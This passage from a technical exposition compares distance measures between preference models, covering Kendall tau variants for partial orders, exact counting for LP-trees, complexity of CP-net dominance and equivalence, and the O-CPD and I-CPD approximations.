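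Two normalised values can still be hard to compare. With 28 pairs of options and p = 0.5, the KTD is 14 and the normalised value is 0.5 whether 14 pairs are in opposite order and the rest agree, or all 28 are one-sided. Only in the first case would the two people often argue about what to choose.

### Pairs that neither model ranks

The average distance from P to itself is 0.5, while all the other versions give 0. P has two extensions, which differ by one swap, so pairing each extension with itself and with the other gives distances of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The average distance is therefore not a metric, because a model with gaps is at a positive distance from itself.

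The effect grows with the number of unranked pairs. A net with three independent binary features, in which a ≻ a', b ≻ b' and c ≻ c', leaves nine of its 28 pairs unranked and has 48 linear extensions. In six of the nine pairs, both outcomes have the same number of worse values, so by symmetry each ranks higher in half of the extensions. Two extensions drawn at random disagree on such a pair with probability 1/2. In each of the other three pairs, one outcome has one worse value and the other has two, as with a'bc and ab'c'. Since a'bc ranks higher in 44 of the 48 extensions, two random extensions disagree on this pair only about 15% of the time. Summed over all nine pairs, the net's average distance from itself is 3.46.

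A pair that both models leave unranked therefore usually adds about one half to the average, but not exactly one half for every pair. The tables don't determine whether an outcome with one worse value is better than an outcome with two. The assumption that every extension has equal weight nearly decides this anyway, because 44 of the 48 extensions rank a'bc above ab'c'. KTD uses no such weights. If another model ranks ab'c' above a'bc, KTD adds p for that pair, while the average adds 0.92.

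### Rankings with ties

All four versions are easy to compute when each model is a ranking with ties. For two such rankings, let r be the number of pairs they put in opposite order, s the number that only the first ties, t the number that only the second ties, and u the number that both tie.

| Version | Distance |
|---|---|
| Closest pair | r |
| Penalty | r + p(s + t) |
| Hausdorff | r + the larger of s and t |
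| Average | r + (s + t + u)/2 |

Breaking each ranking's ties in the other's order, and breaking shared ties the same way in both, gives the closest pair of tie-free rankings. These differ only on the r pairs that the original rankings already put in opposite order.

For the Hausdorff distance, an opponent breaks the first ranking's ties to maximize the distance, and we then break the second's to minimize it. We copy the opponent's order wherever the second ranking has a tie, so those pairs add nothing to the distance. The opponent's best choice is to order the s pairs opposite to the second ranking, for a total of r + s. Exchanging the rankings' roles gives r + t, and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two totals. Brandenburg and colleagues credit Fagin and several co-authors with the underlying construction, which breaks the ties of one ranking in the order, or the reversed order,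 of the other.

The Hausdorff distance is between one and two times the penalty distance with p = 0.5, because the larger of s and t is at least half their sum and at most the whole sum. Each distance therefore approximates the other within a factor of two. The Hausdorff distance reaches twice the penalty distance when one model is a complete ranking and the other ties everything. For n outcomes, the Hausdorff distance is then n(n-1)/2, the same as between two exactly opposite rankings, and the penalty distance is half of that.

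The distances produced by any two positive penalties are also within a constant factor of each other. The closest-pair distance is not within a constant factor of these, because it can be 0 when they are large. Neither is the average, which can be large between identical rankings. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, by Fagin's group, proposes several metrics for such rankings, gives efficient algorithms for them, and proves that the metrics are within constant multiples of each other.

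For top k lists, Fagin and colleagues compare two lists only on the items that appear in at least one of them, and place unlisted items below listed ones in an unknown order. No pair can be missing from both lists, so u = 0. The two lists have the same length, so each omits the same number of the other's items, and s = t. The average, the Hausdorff distance and the penalty distance with p = 0.5 are therefore equal, which Fagin and colleagues call somewhat surprising. P and Q also satisfy u = 0 and s = t.

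However, none of these distances is a metric on top k lists. Consider the lists (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The distance from the first to the second is 1 and from the second to the third is 2, but from the first to the third it is 4 + 2p, which violates the triangle inequality for every p. This happens because each comparison uses a different set of items. If every comparison includes all four items, with the unlisted ones tied at the bottom, the distances become 1 + 2p, 2 + 2p and 4 + 2p, and the triangle inequality holds for every p of at least 0.5. A shop that compares customers' lists of favourites therefore needs to choose one set of items to use in every comparison.

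Computing these distances takes little longer than counting inversions. Brandenburg and colleagues compute both the closest-pair and the Hausdorff distance in O(n log n) time. *Partial rankings* (2018) reduces this to O(n log n / log log n) for the penalty and Hausdorff versions. It also gives an O(n log b) algorithm, where b is the number of tied groups in the ranking with fewer such groups. If people in a survey sort a thousand items into five grades, b is 5.

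### General partial orders

Ties are transitive, so the outcomes in a ranking with ties fall into groups, and we can break the ties in each group without affecting the rest. Incomparability need not be transitive, so a partial order may not have such groups. In the smallest example, x ≻ y and z is incomparable to both. This partial order has three linear extensions, xyz, xzy and zxy. The table compares it with three complete rankings.

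| Complete ranking | Closest pair | Hausdorff | Average | Penalty, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xzy | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| yzx | 2 | 3 | 7/3 | 2 |

The rankings xyz and xzy are equally far from the partial order under the penalty, which only counts the two pairs that the order leaves open. The Hausdorff and average distances are smaller for xzy because z is in the middle, so no extension can differ from that ranking on both pairs.

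The last row shows the source of the difficulty. Only x and y are in opposite order, so the formula for ties would give a closest-pair distance of 1. But the partial order forces x above y, while yzx needs z below y and above x. No extension can meet all these conditions, so each one also reverses the order of z and at least one of x and y, and the true distance is 2.

Such knock-on effects can occur between people who never contradict each other directly. Suppose one person prefers x to y and z to w, and another prefers y to z and w to x. No complete ranking satisfies both people, because their preferences together form a loop. The closest two extensions are 3 apart, but KTD with p = 0.5 is 2, because each of the four one-sided pairs adds 0.5. The closest-pair distance is therefore not always the smallest of the four distances.

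The penalty version is still easy to compute. Computing KTD means checking each pair of outcomes separately, which takes O(n²) time for n outcomes if two tables already record how each model treats every pair. If the data contain only some of the preferences and the rest follow by transitivity, deriving the missing ones first takes longer, but still polynomial time.

Brandenburg and colleagues proved that deciding whether the closest-pair distance is at most a given number is *NP-complete*, even when one of the two orders is a complete ranking. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but a "yes" answer is easy to check given a suitable extension as proof.

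Their proof starts from a drawing problem that other researchers had shown to be NP-complete. Points lie in a fixed order on an upper line, and each point on a lower line connects to four of them. The task is to order the lower points so that the connecting lines cross as few times as possible. The proof replaces each lower point with a chain of twelve outcomes. Four represent the point's connecting lines, and the other eight add a large enough penalty to prevent two chains from mixing. The partial order ranks all the outcomes within each chain but leaves outcomes in different chains incomparable.

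The partial orders in the proof are therefore ordinary. Someone who ranks a dozen restaurants, a dozen films and a dozen books, but never compares items across categories, has preferences of this form, and the problem becomes hard as the number of categories grows. But an acyclic CP-net never induces such an order, because its best outcome ranks above all the others. So the proof does not show that the distance is hard to compute for orders induced by CP-nets, even when those orders are written out in full.

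For the Hausdorff distance, the same question is *coNP-complete*, the corresponding term for problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. This follows from the closest-pair result by reversing the complete ranking. On each pair, any extension disagrees with either the ranking or its reversal, so its distances to the two add up to n(n-1)/2. The extension farthest from a ranking is therefore the closest to its reversal. In the table above, yzx is the reversal of xzy and has a closest-pair distance of 2, so the Hausdorff distance for xzy is 3 - 2 = 1.

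Brandenburg and colleagues also show how to approximate the closest-pair distance between a partial order and a complete ranking to within a factor of two:

1. For each pair, draw an arrow from the higher to the lower outcome. Follow the partial order where it ranks the pair, and the complete ranking elsewhere.
2. If the arrows form no loop, they give the closest extension. Otherwise, the task is to turn round as few as possible of the arrows that came from the complete ranking.
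3. Solve an easier version, a linear programme in which an arrow can point partly one way and partly the other. The solution gives a lower bound on the number of arrows to turn.
4. Point each arrow in its stronger direction. Then pick an outcome, put every other outcome above or below it according to the arrows, and repeat within each part. It is always possible to pick outcomes so that the total cost is at most twice the lower bound.

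For the partial order x ≻ y and the ranking yzx, the arrows form a loop from x to y to z and back to x. Reversing either the arrow from y to z or the one from z to x breaks the loop. This reversal adds 1 to the 1 already counted for x and y, which the partial order and the ranking put in opposite order, so the total is 2.

An earlier method for a more general problem guaranteed a factor of three. The improvement to two relies on the arrows from a complete ranking never forming a loop among themselves. It doesn't cover two partial orders, a case the 2011 report lists as an open problem. The factor-of-two guarantee also doesn't carry over to the Hausdorff distance. If the closest-pair distance is 40% of n(n-1)/2, an estimate within a factor of two may be as high as 80%, and subtracting that estimate from n(n-1)/2 would give a Hausdorff distance of 20% instead of 60%.

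The footrule can also replace Kendall tau here, because the Diaconis-Graham inequality holds for every pair of extensions and therefore for the smallest distance, the Hausdorff distance and the average. But computing a footrule version still requires searching the extensions. In a companion report, Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier give constant-factor approximations for the smallest footrule distance between a complete ranking and the extensions of a partial order.

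The average distance is hard to compute because a fast method for it would also give a fast method for counting the linear extensions of a partial order, a problem Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved #P-complete in 1991. The small example shows how to get the count from average distances. The average distance is 2/3 to xzy and 1 to zxy. These rankings differ only in the order of x and z, so the difference of 1/3 is the share of extensions with x above z minus the share with z above x. The two shares add to 1, so they are 2/3 and 1/3. Adding x ≻ z to the partial order therefore keeps 2/3 of the extensions. The same method shows that half of those have y above z, and adding y ≻ z leaves one extension. That extension is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the total, so there are three. Exact averages are impractical to compute for large partial orders in general, but random samples of extensions can estimate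 them.

| Version | Two rankings with ties | A complete ranking and a partial order |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | O(n log n) | O(n²) |
| Closest pair | O(n log n) | NP-complete, approximable within a factor of 2 |
| Hausdorff | O(n log n) | coNP-complete |
| Average | O(n log n) | as hard as counting extensions |

When a committee has two members with complete rankings, either member's ranking minimises the total Kendall tau distance, so it can serve as the consensus. If one member has a partial order instead, finding the best consensus is already NP-hard for the closest-pair distance and coNP-hard for the Hausdorff distance.

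### Ignorance or refusal to rank

The right version of the distance depends mainly on why the pair is unranked. Suppose a customer has a complete ranking but has told the shop only part of it. Each linear extension of that part is then a candidate for her real ranking. If P and Q describe two such customers, their real rankings might be anywhere from 2 to 4 apart. The closest-pair distance gives the lower end. The Hausdorff distance does not give the upper end, because it compares each extension of one model with the nearest extension of the other. The average gives the expected distance, provided that all extensions are equally likely. This can reasonably be above zero for two customers who reported the same partial ranking, since their complete rankings may differ.

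Suppose instead that a person has considered the pair and declines to rank it, as with the pyramids and the giant panda. There is then no hidden ranking to guess. Two people who both decline agree with each other, so the pair should add nothing to the distance between them. Someone who declines differs from someone who ranks the pair, but less than two people with opposite preferences differ from each other. KTD treats these cases this way. The same reasoning applies to deliberate ties.

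CP-nets complicate this because they leave some pairs of options unranked only because the language can't express the comparison. Suppose one person's complete ranking is ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b ≻ a'b', and another's is the same except that ab' and a'b are swapped. Both people have the tables of P, and no CP-net can record the difference between them. KTD therefore puts them at distance 0, although both ranked every option and their rankings are 1 apart. For such people, KTD measures the distance between the preferences they could express, which may be smaller than the distance between their full preferences.

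KTD is nevertheless the natural baseline for CP-nets, since it is a metric and the only one of the four that remains easy to compute once the orders are written out. Anyone who uses it can also record the numbers of one-sided pairs and shared gaps, since the same pass over the pairs finds them. If most pairs fall into those two groups, the distance depends more on how one interprets missing comparisons than on stated disagreement.

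## Finding out whether the exact distance can be computed

Large compact models induce orderings that are too long to write out, so computing the exact distance between two such models requires counting disagreements without checking every pair. This is possible for LP-trees and for special cases of CP-nets. For other CP-nets, the published evidence of hardness is weaker than it first appears.

### Counting disagreements between LP-trees

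Li and Kazimipour's algorithm, LpDis, relies on the fact that exactly one node of an LP-tree decides each pair of outcomes, the first node where they differ. In the first traveller's tree, the date node decides the 16 pairs of flights with different dates. The time-of-day node decides the 8 pairs with the same date but different times of day, and the stop-over node decides the remaining 4.

Each of the 28 pairs is therefore decided by one node in each tree. For every combination of a node from the first tree and a node from the second, LpDis counts the disagreements among the pairs that both nodes decide, then adds up the counts.

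Many combinations of nodes share no pairs. This happens when their branches conflict, for instance when one node applies only to day flights and the other only to night flights. It also happens when one node's feature appears above the other node in the latter's tree, because outcomes that reach the lower node already agree on that feature. In all other cases, one of two formulas gives the number of disagreements. Let d(X) be the number of values of feature X.

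If both nodes carry the same feature, the number is

ℓ × ∏ d(X) × ∏ d(Y)²

Here ℓ is the number of value pairs that the two tables rank in opposite order, counted once for each combination of parent values that the branches allow. X contains the features above either node, except those fixed by a branch or the parent combination. Y contains the features above neither node, except the one the nodes carry. The two outcomes must agree on X, which leaves d(X) choices, but each can take any values on Y, which gives d(Y)² choices.

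If the nodes carry different features F and G, the number is

[d(F)(d(F) - 1)/2] × [d(G)(d(G) - 1)/2] × ∏ d(X) × ∏ d(Y)²

X now runs over the features that are above at least one of the two nodes and that no branch fixes. Y runs over the features other than F and G that are above neither node. The first two factors count the ways to choose two values of F and two values of G, and both are 1 for binary features. The trees disagree when one outcome has the better value of F and the other has the better value of G.

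For the flights, the first traveller's date node contributes 9 disagreements:

- With the second traveller's time-of-day node, the features differ and only the stop-over remains free, so the count is 2² = 4.
- With his date node for day flights, the preferences are opposite and the stop-over is again free, so the count is 1 × 2² = 4.
- With his stop-over node for night flights, the features differ and nothing remains free, so the count is 1.
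- With his date node for night flights, the count is 0 because both travellers prefer to leave early.

The first traveller's time-of-day node shares pairs only with the second traveller's time-of-day node. Their preferences are opposite, the date can take two values, and the stop-over is free, so the count is 1 × 2 × 2² = 8. The stop-over node contributes 3, one from day flights, where the travellers disagree only if the flight leaves just in time, and two from night flights, where they disagree for either date. The total is 9 + 8 + 3 = 20, as before.

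The table also shows how many pairs each combination of nodes shares. A dash means that there are none.

| First traveller's node | Time of day | Date, day flights | Stop-over, day flights | Stop-over, night flights | Date, night flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | – | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Time of day | 8 of 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Stop-over | – | – | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | – |

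In this breakdown, the travellers disagree on 15 pairs because they prefer opposite values of the same feature, and on 5 because they consider different features more important. A retailer that groups its customers could use such a breakdown to explain why two customers are far apart.

Two nodes with different features disagree on exactly half of the pairs they share, regardless of the preferences in their tables. For any two values of each feature, either one outcome has both preferred values or each outcome has one, and the nodes disagree only in the second case.

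The printed pseudocode passes the running total into each recursive call and then adds the result to the same total. Implemented literally, it would give 50 for the flights, although there are only 28 pairs, so programmers should follow the worked example above instead.

### How large the trees can be

Li and Kazimipour measure a tree by the total size of its tables and prove that the running time of LpDis is at most proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, so it is at most quadratic for trees of similar size. The bound holds even if the trees rank the features' importance differently and give them different parents.

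LpDis was tested on random trees with up to 20 binary features, with 1,000 trials for each number of features. With 10 features it was about 1,000 times faster than checking every pair of outcomes, which became impractical beyond 11 features. With 20 features LpDis took about 15 seconds on average. A second experiment limited each feature to five parents and each tree to n² nodes, where n is the number of features. LpDis then took about 25 seconds with 50 binary features, which give about 6 × 10²⁹ pairs of outcomes.

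The second result is more impressive, because merge sort is competitive at 20 features. A traversal of an LP-tree lists the outcomes from best to worst if it always takes the preferred branch first. Merge sort can then compare two lists of a million outcomes in a few seconds at most on an ordinary computer. Li and Kazimipour did not include this method in their experiments. The method is infeasible at 50 features, because each list would have about 10¹⁵ entries.

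The quadratic bound is less helpful for a tree that branches at every node, because such a tree has 2^n - 1 nodes, or 1,048,575 for 20 features.

LpDis also assumes that both trees induce complete rankings. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) give two conditions for this, that every feature appears on every branch and that every row ranks all the values it covers. If a branch omits a feature, no node decides between two outcomes that differ only in that feature, so they are incomparable. Li and Kazimipour leave such trees to future work.

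Missing features alone seem to require little extra work. Suppose the first tree decides t pairs, the second decides u, and c pairs are decided by both. Then t + u - 2c pairs are decided by only one tree, and KTD is the number of disagreements plus p(t + u - 2c). All three counts come from the same node-by-node products.

### Why a single comparison can be hard in a CP-net

Fargier and Mengin write both LP-trees and CP-nets as sets of statements of the form "if this condition holds, prefer w to w', whatever the values of the features in V". In an LP-tree, V contains every feature below the node, so a single statement ranks any two outcomes that the node decides. In a CP-net, V is empty, so a statement ranks only swap pairs, and every other preference has to follow from a chain of them.

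The chain may have to change features on which the two outcomes agree. Take the diner who prefers meat to fish, fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish, and white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. This net ranks meat with fish soup and red wine above fish with fish soup and white wine. The soup is the same in both dinners, but the shortest chain of worsening flips changes it and then changes it back:

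```
meat, fish soup, red wine
→ meat, vegetable soup, red wine      (fish soup is better before meat)
→ meat, vegetable soup, white wine    (red is better with vegetable soup)
→ fish, vegetable soup, white wine    (meat is better than fish)
→ fish, fish soup, white wine         (vegetable soup is better before fish)
```

There is no chain of two flips, because changing red wine to white while the soup is fish soup would be an improvement.

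Allen and colleagues generated every acyclic CP-net with up to four binary features and found the shortest chain for every ranked pair. The longest had two flips for two features, four for three features and six for four. Long detours were rare. In the four-feature nets, about 95% of the ranked pairs that differed in two features needed only two flips, although 39,360 cases needed six. Allen and colleagues conjecture that the expected length grows only polynomially with the number of features. This is encouraging for typical comparisons, but it concerns only averages, and even a short chain can be hard to find among exponentially many outcomes.

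The worst-case complexity of the dominance test depends on the graph. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) collects the known results and adds a stronger one.

| Graph of a CP-net with binary features | Dominance test |
|---|---|
| No loop, even if one ignores the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
| Acyclic, with only polynomially many paths between any two features | NP-complete |
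| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard, not known to be in NP |
| Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

The number of paths limits the length of a chain. A binary feature cannot flip back until one of its parents has flipped, so it can flip at most one more time than all its parents combined. In the dinner net, the main course can flip once, the soup twice and the wine three times. By the same reasoning, a feature can flip at most as many times as there are paths that end at it, counting the feature alone as a path. If there are few paths, every chain is short enough to serve as a proof that can be checked quickly, so the problem is in NP. If there are exponentially many, the limit is too large to be useful for this argument.

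### A comparison as hard as a logic puzzle

Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that the dominance test is NP-hard even for acyclic binary nets in which no feature has more than three parents and no two features are linked by more than one path. An earlier proof used features with up to six parents.

They start from a standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. They convert the formula into a CP-net whose features we can think of as lights, all of them off at first:

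- Each variable has two lights, T and F. Neither has a parent, and on is always better than off.
- Each appearance of a variable in a clause has its own light. If x appears without "not", on is better only while x's T is on and its F is off. For "not x", on is better only while F is on and T is off. Otherwise off is better.
- Each clause has a light for which on is better only while at least one of its three appearance lights is on.

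The question is whether a chain of *improving flips* (worsening flips in reverse) leads from all lights off to the outcome with the variable and clause lights on and the appearance lights off.

In every such chain, both T and F must go on for each variable, and neither can go off again. If T goes on first, the variable counts as true for a period and never counts as false. If F goes on first, the reverse holds. The order therefore fixes one value for each variable, and a clause light can go on only if one of these values makes the clause true. Once all the clause lights are on, the remaining variable lights can go on and the appearance lights can go off.

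So the second outcome ranks above the first exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. If none does, the two outcomes are incomparable, because no chain of improving flips can turn the variable lights off again. Testing for incomparability is therefore coNP-hard for the same nets. The conversion takes little computation. A formula with four variables and two clauses becomes a net with 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 features, which is small to write down but has 65,536 outcomes.

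These results rule out a fast general method for comparing single pairs unless P = NP (every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm). They don't by themselves show that KTD is hard to compute, because KTD is a total over all pairs, and a total can sometimes be computed without working out each term.

### Deciding whether the distance is zero

Loreggia and colleagues claim in their Proposition 3.2 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two CP-nets have KTD = 0. If that were right, computing KTD would also be hard, since anyone who knows the distance knows whether it is zero.

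However, the claim fails for the nets their paper is about, which are acyclic and have a complete, explicit table for every feature. For such nets, the tables show directly whether the orderings are the same.

The argument starts with swap pairs, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in only one feature. Suppose a chain of worsening flips leads from one outcome to another that differs from it only in feature B. Because the graph has no loops, at least one of the features that flip along the way has parents that never flip. The same row of that feature's table applies throughout, so each flip moves it further down the same ranking and it cannot return to its original value. Only B has a different value at the end, so this feature must be B. The chain therefore ranks the two outcomes in the order given by B's row, which means that in an acyclic net, no chain of flips can change how the tables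 rank a swap pair.

It follows that the induced ordering determines the tables, apart from redundant parents:

1. If two nets induce the same ordering, they rank every swap pair in the same way.
2. They therefore give the same ranking of each feature's values for every combination of values of the other features.
3. That ranking depends on a definite set of other features. After we remove all redundant parents, both nets have exactly this set as the feature's parents, and the same rows.

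Conversely, two nets with the same reduced tables have the same worsening flips, and so the same chains and the same ordering.

Removing redundant parents is easy. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the preference over a₁ and a₂ has parents C and D:

| Parent values | Preference |
|---|---|
| c₁, d₁ | a₂ ≻ a₁ |
| c₁, d₂ | a₂ ≻ a₁ |
| c₂, d₁ | a₁ ≻ a₂ |
| c₂, d₂ | a₁ ≻ a₂ |

Changing d₁ to d₂ never changes the preference, but changing c₁ to c₂ does, so D is redundant and the table shrinks to two rows that depend only on C. Allen and colleagues note that checking a table for redundant parents takes time polynomial in the size of the table. The check matters when a program fills in the tables at random, because with binary features, half of all possible one-parent tables and 37.5% of two-parent tables have a redundant parent.

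For two nets with 20 binary features and at most two parents per feature, checking whether KTD is zero therefore requires comparing at most 75 rows from each net. Any row on which the tables disagree also gives a pair of outcomes that the two nets rank in opposite order.

Loreggia and colleagues assume that their nets have no redundant parents, so for them the test is whether the two sets of tables are identical. They say in their introduction that KTD is zero only when the nets have the same structure and the same tables. That statement and Proposition 3.2 can both be true only if P = NP.

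### Where equivalence is hard

The proof of Proposition 3.2 relies on a cited result. Loreggia and colleagues credit Santhanam, Basu and Honavar's *Verifying Preferential Equivalence and Subsumption via Model Checking* (2013) with showing that verifying whether two CP-nets are equivalent, meaning that they induce the same ordering, is NP-complete. That paper's abstract instead describes a practical method that translates two sets of preference statements into a system of states and transitions and uses standard verification software to test whether the sets are equivalent. If they are not, the method returns a preference that follows from one set but not the other. It covers CP-nets and several richer languages.

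*Representing & Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences* (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2014), a tutorial by the same three authors, lists the equivalence of two sets of preference statements as PSPACE-complete, not NP-complete, and credits the result to their 2013 paper. The listing is for preference statements in general, and some of the tutorial's languages can also rank features by importance. A hardness result for a broad class need not hold for a narrower one. The dominance test, for example, is PSPACE-complete in general but takes polynomial time for tree-shaped binary nets.

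The easy test can fail when the preferences form a loop. In the inconsistent net from earlier, somebody prefers b given a, b' given a', a' given b, and a given b'. Its four outcomes form a cycle, so each one ranks above every other. If we reverse all four rows, the cycle runs the other way but each outcome still ranks above every other, so the two nets induce the same relation even though they disagree on every row.

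The test still works on nets with loops if both nets have complete tables and are consistent, meaning that no outcome ranks above itself. The rows then rank every swap pair, and a chain in the opposite direction would create a cycle, which consistency rules out. The diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine has a net with a loop that meets both conditions. But checking whether a net with loops is consistent is itself PSPACE-complete, according to the tutorial.

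Equivalence can also be hard to check when the tables are not written out. A short logical expression can describe the preferences over a feature with 30 parents, while the explicit table would have more than a billion rows. Allen and colleagues point out that detecting a redundant parent is coNP-complete when the input is an arbitrary logical expression. This is consistent with their fast check for explicit tables, because the expression can be exponentially shorter than the table.

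In 2021, Fargier and Mengin still described equivalence as a question that earlier work on these languages had not addressed, which is another reason not to treat the 2018 proposition as settled.

Loreggia and colleagues also conjecture that computing the distance is hard for O-legal nets, which share an order of the features in which every feature comes after its parents. They argue that such nets have at most n - 2 paths between any two features, but there can be far more. If each of 20 features depends on the two before it, there are 6,765 paths from the first feature to the last, even though the tables have only 75 rows in total.

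The conjecture needs no such argument for the dominance test. Every acyclic net has an order in which parents come first, so the result of Lukasiewicz and Malizia applies directly. Comparing reduced tables decides whether KTD is zero for O-legal nets, as it does for all acyclic nets.

### What remains of the case that KTD is hard

Loreggia and colleagues also conjecture that computing KTD is intractable because the induced orderings can be exponentially larger than the nets. The conjecture is plausible, but without the proposition, nothing in their paper proves it. Exponential size alone doesn't establish intractability, since LP-trees also induce exponentially long rankings and LpDis still computes exact distances between them.

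Some CP-nets allow an exact calculation too. Take two nets with n binary features and no arrows, and suppose that they have opposite preferences on k of the features. Both nets rank a pair only if the outcomes differ solely within those k features, in which case the orders are opposite, or solely outside them, in which case the orders are the same. The numbers of such pairs are

- opposite order: r = 2^(n-k) × (3^k - 2^k)
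- same order: s = 2^k × (3^(n-k) - 2^(n-k))

Each net ranks 3^n - 2^n pairs in total, so

KTD = r + 2p(3^n - 2^n - r - s).

For P and Q, n is 2 and k is 1, so r and s are both 2 and the formula gives 2 + 2p, as before. For 20 features, 5 of them with opposite preferences, and p = 0.5, KTD is 3,027,619,377. Only 6,914,048, or about 0.2%, comes from pairs in opposite order. The rest comes from one-sided pairs, so the exact distance between these nets mostly measures how the two people's gaps differ.

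For nets with arrows, one way to prove that computing KTD is hard would be to show that counting the pairs a single net ranks is hard. Reversing every row of an acyclic net reverses its whole induced ordering, so the KTD between the net and its reversal is the number of pairs the net ranks, for any value of p. Computing KTD is therefore at least as hard as counting those pairs.

Easy comparisons do not guarantee that the exact distance is easy to compute. In a tree-shaped net with binary features, comparing any single pair takes polynomial time, but there are exponentially many pairs to count. Counting can be hard even when each case is easy to check, as with counting the linear extensions of a partial order.

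KTD between CP-nets with binary features can be computed in a polynomial amount of memory, although the computation may take exponential time. A program can test the pairs one after another, reusing the same memory for each test, and the running count needs only about 2n bits.

For small acyclic nets, there is a faster way that avoids separate dominance tests:

1. List the outcomes from worst to best in a linear extension of the net.
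2. Give each outcome a row of bits, one for every outcome. Mark the outcomes that are one worsening flip below it, and copy in all the marks from their rows, which are already complete.
3. Do the same for the second net, then compare the two tables pair by pair.

The marks in an outcome's row show every outcome that ranks below it. Memory is the main limit, because each additional binary feature quadruples the size of the table.

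| Binary features | Outcomes | Memory for one table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.13 megabytes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 134 megabytes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 137 gigabytes |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 141 terabytes |

An ordinary laptop can therefore hold the tables for two nets with 15 features, while 20 features need a large server. It is probably possible to compute one exact distance between nets of this size, whatever the answer to the complexity question. But grouping a thousand customers requires 499,500 distances. For work on that scale, and for larger nets, Loreggia and colleagues propose O-CPD and I-CPD, two approximations that use only the preference tables.

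## Approximating the distance from the tables of two CP-nets

O-CPD and I-CPD both add up a weight for each row on which the two nets' preference tables disagree. The two sums differ only in their weights. O-CPD requires O-legal nets, which share a feature order, while I-CPD works for any two acyclic nets. Loreggia and colleagues define both for binary features only.

### Giving each feature the same parents

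A program can match two tables row by row only if the feature has the same parents in both nets. In our earlier example, feature A has one row in nets P and Q but two in R, where the preference over A depends on B. To give A the same parents in all three nets, we add a redundant arrow from B to A in P and Q, and repeat A's row for each value of B.

| Feature | Condition | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
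| B | none | b ≻ b' | b ≻ b' | b ≻ b' |
| A | b | a ≻ a' | a' ≻ a | a ≻ a' |
| A | b' | a ≻ a' | a' ≻ a | a' ≻ a |

The copying doesn't change any induced ordering. P and R now disagree on one row, Q and R disagree on another, and P and Q disagree on both.

In general, each feature gets every parent it has in either net. If it has j parents in one net and k in the combined set, each of its 2^j rows in that net becomes 2^(k-j) rows. This adds 2^k - 2^j rows in total, though Loreggia and colleagues give that figure as the number of copies of each row.

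The approximation takes little computation as long as the original tables are small. A combined table has at most as many rows as the product of the two original tables' row counts. If two nets have 20 features, at most two parents per feature and a shared feature order, each net has at most 75 rows in total, and the combined tables have at most 271.

Each row in the table of a feature with k parents fixes the values of k of the other n - 1 features and leaves the rest free, so it determines the preference in 2^(n-1-k) swap pairs. Both approximations multiply this number by a factor to account for pairs of outcomes that differ in more than one feature.

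### O-CPD

O-CPD turns each net into a complete ranking of outcomes and takes the normalised Kendall tau distance between the two rankings. Both rankings use the same order of the features, in which each feature comes after its parents in both nets. We compare two outcomes on the first feature in that order where they differ. They have the same values for that feature's parents, which come earlier, so a single row of its preference table in each net determines which outcome ranks higher.

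Each ranking is a linear extension of its net's partial order. It is also the ranking of an LP-tree in which the order of importance is the same on every branch. Li and Kazimipour's LpDis could therefore compute O-CPD, and it would also handle features with more than two values. For binary features there is a simpler formula. Each differing row adds

2^(n-1-k+f)

where f is the number of features that come after the row's own feature in the order. O-CPD is the sum of these weights divided by the number of pairs of outcomes, 2^(n-1)(2^n - 1).

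The exponent comes from counting the pairs that one row decides. The two outcomes in each pair differ in the row's feature and agree on all n - 1 - f features before it. The row fixes k of those earlier features, and each of the others can take two values. Each of the f later features can take either value in each outcome, which gives four combinations per feature. The row therefore decides 2^(n-1-f-k) × 4^f = 2^(n-1-k+f) pairs.

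P and Q differ only in their preference over A. If A comes first in the order, f is 1 and the row decides 4 of the 6 pairs, so O-CPD is 2/3. If B comes first, f is 0 and the row decides 2 pairs, so O-CPD is 1/3. With p = 0.5, the normalised KTD is 1/2. Neither P nor Q has any arrows, so there is no reason to choose one order over the other.

A feature's influence on O-CPD halves with each step down the order. The first feature decides slightly more than half of all pairs, so O-CPD is above 1/2 whenever two people disagree about that feature. With ten features, a disagreement about the last one adds only 1/1,023 to the distance. These weights make sense where arrows force the order, because a parent's preference takes priority over its child's, but without arrows they add priorities that nobody expressed.

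O-CPD is a metric if every comparison uses the same order. It inherits symmetry and the triangle inequality from the Kendall tau distance. It is zero only when two nets induce the same ordering, because nets that induce different orderings rank some swap pair differently, and their linear extensions preserve that difference.

Choosing a new order for each pair of nets breaks the triangle inequality. Let S be the reverse of P, with a' ≻ a and b' ≻ b. P and Q are 1/3 apart with B first, and Q and S are 1/3 apart with A first, but P and S are 1 apart in either order.

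Some groups have no common order. Suppose one person's net has an arrow from A to B, another's has one from B to C, and a third's has one from C to A. Any two of these nets share an order, but the three together don't. O-CPD can compare each pair separately, but it does not give a metric on the group.

### I-CPD

I-CPD replaces the position in a shared order with the number of *successors*, the features that depend directly on the row's feature in either net. Each differing row adds

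2^(n-1-k+s)

where s is the number of successors. The copying step may create a loop, for instance if A depends on B in one net and B depends on A in the other. This does no harm, because the method only compares rows and the induced orderings stay the same.

Loreggia and colleagues explain the weight as the number of preferences that a changed row reverses, either directly or through part of the transitive closure (the preferences that follow from chains of flips). If no successor is also a parent, the exponent matches the one obtained by counting the pairs of outcomes that differ in the row's feature, have any values for its successors, and agree on everything else. There are 2^(n-1-k-s) × 4^s = 2^(n-1-k+s) such pairs.

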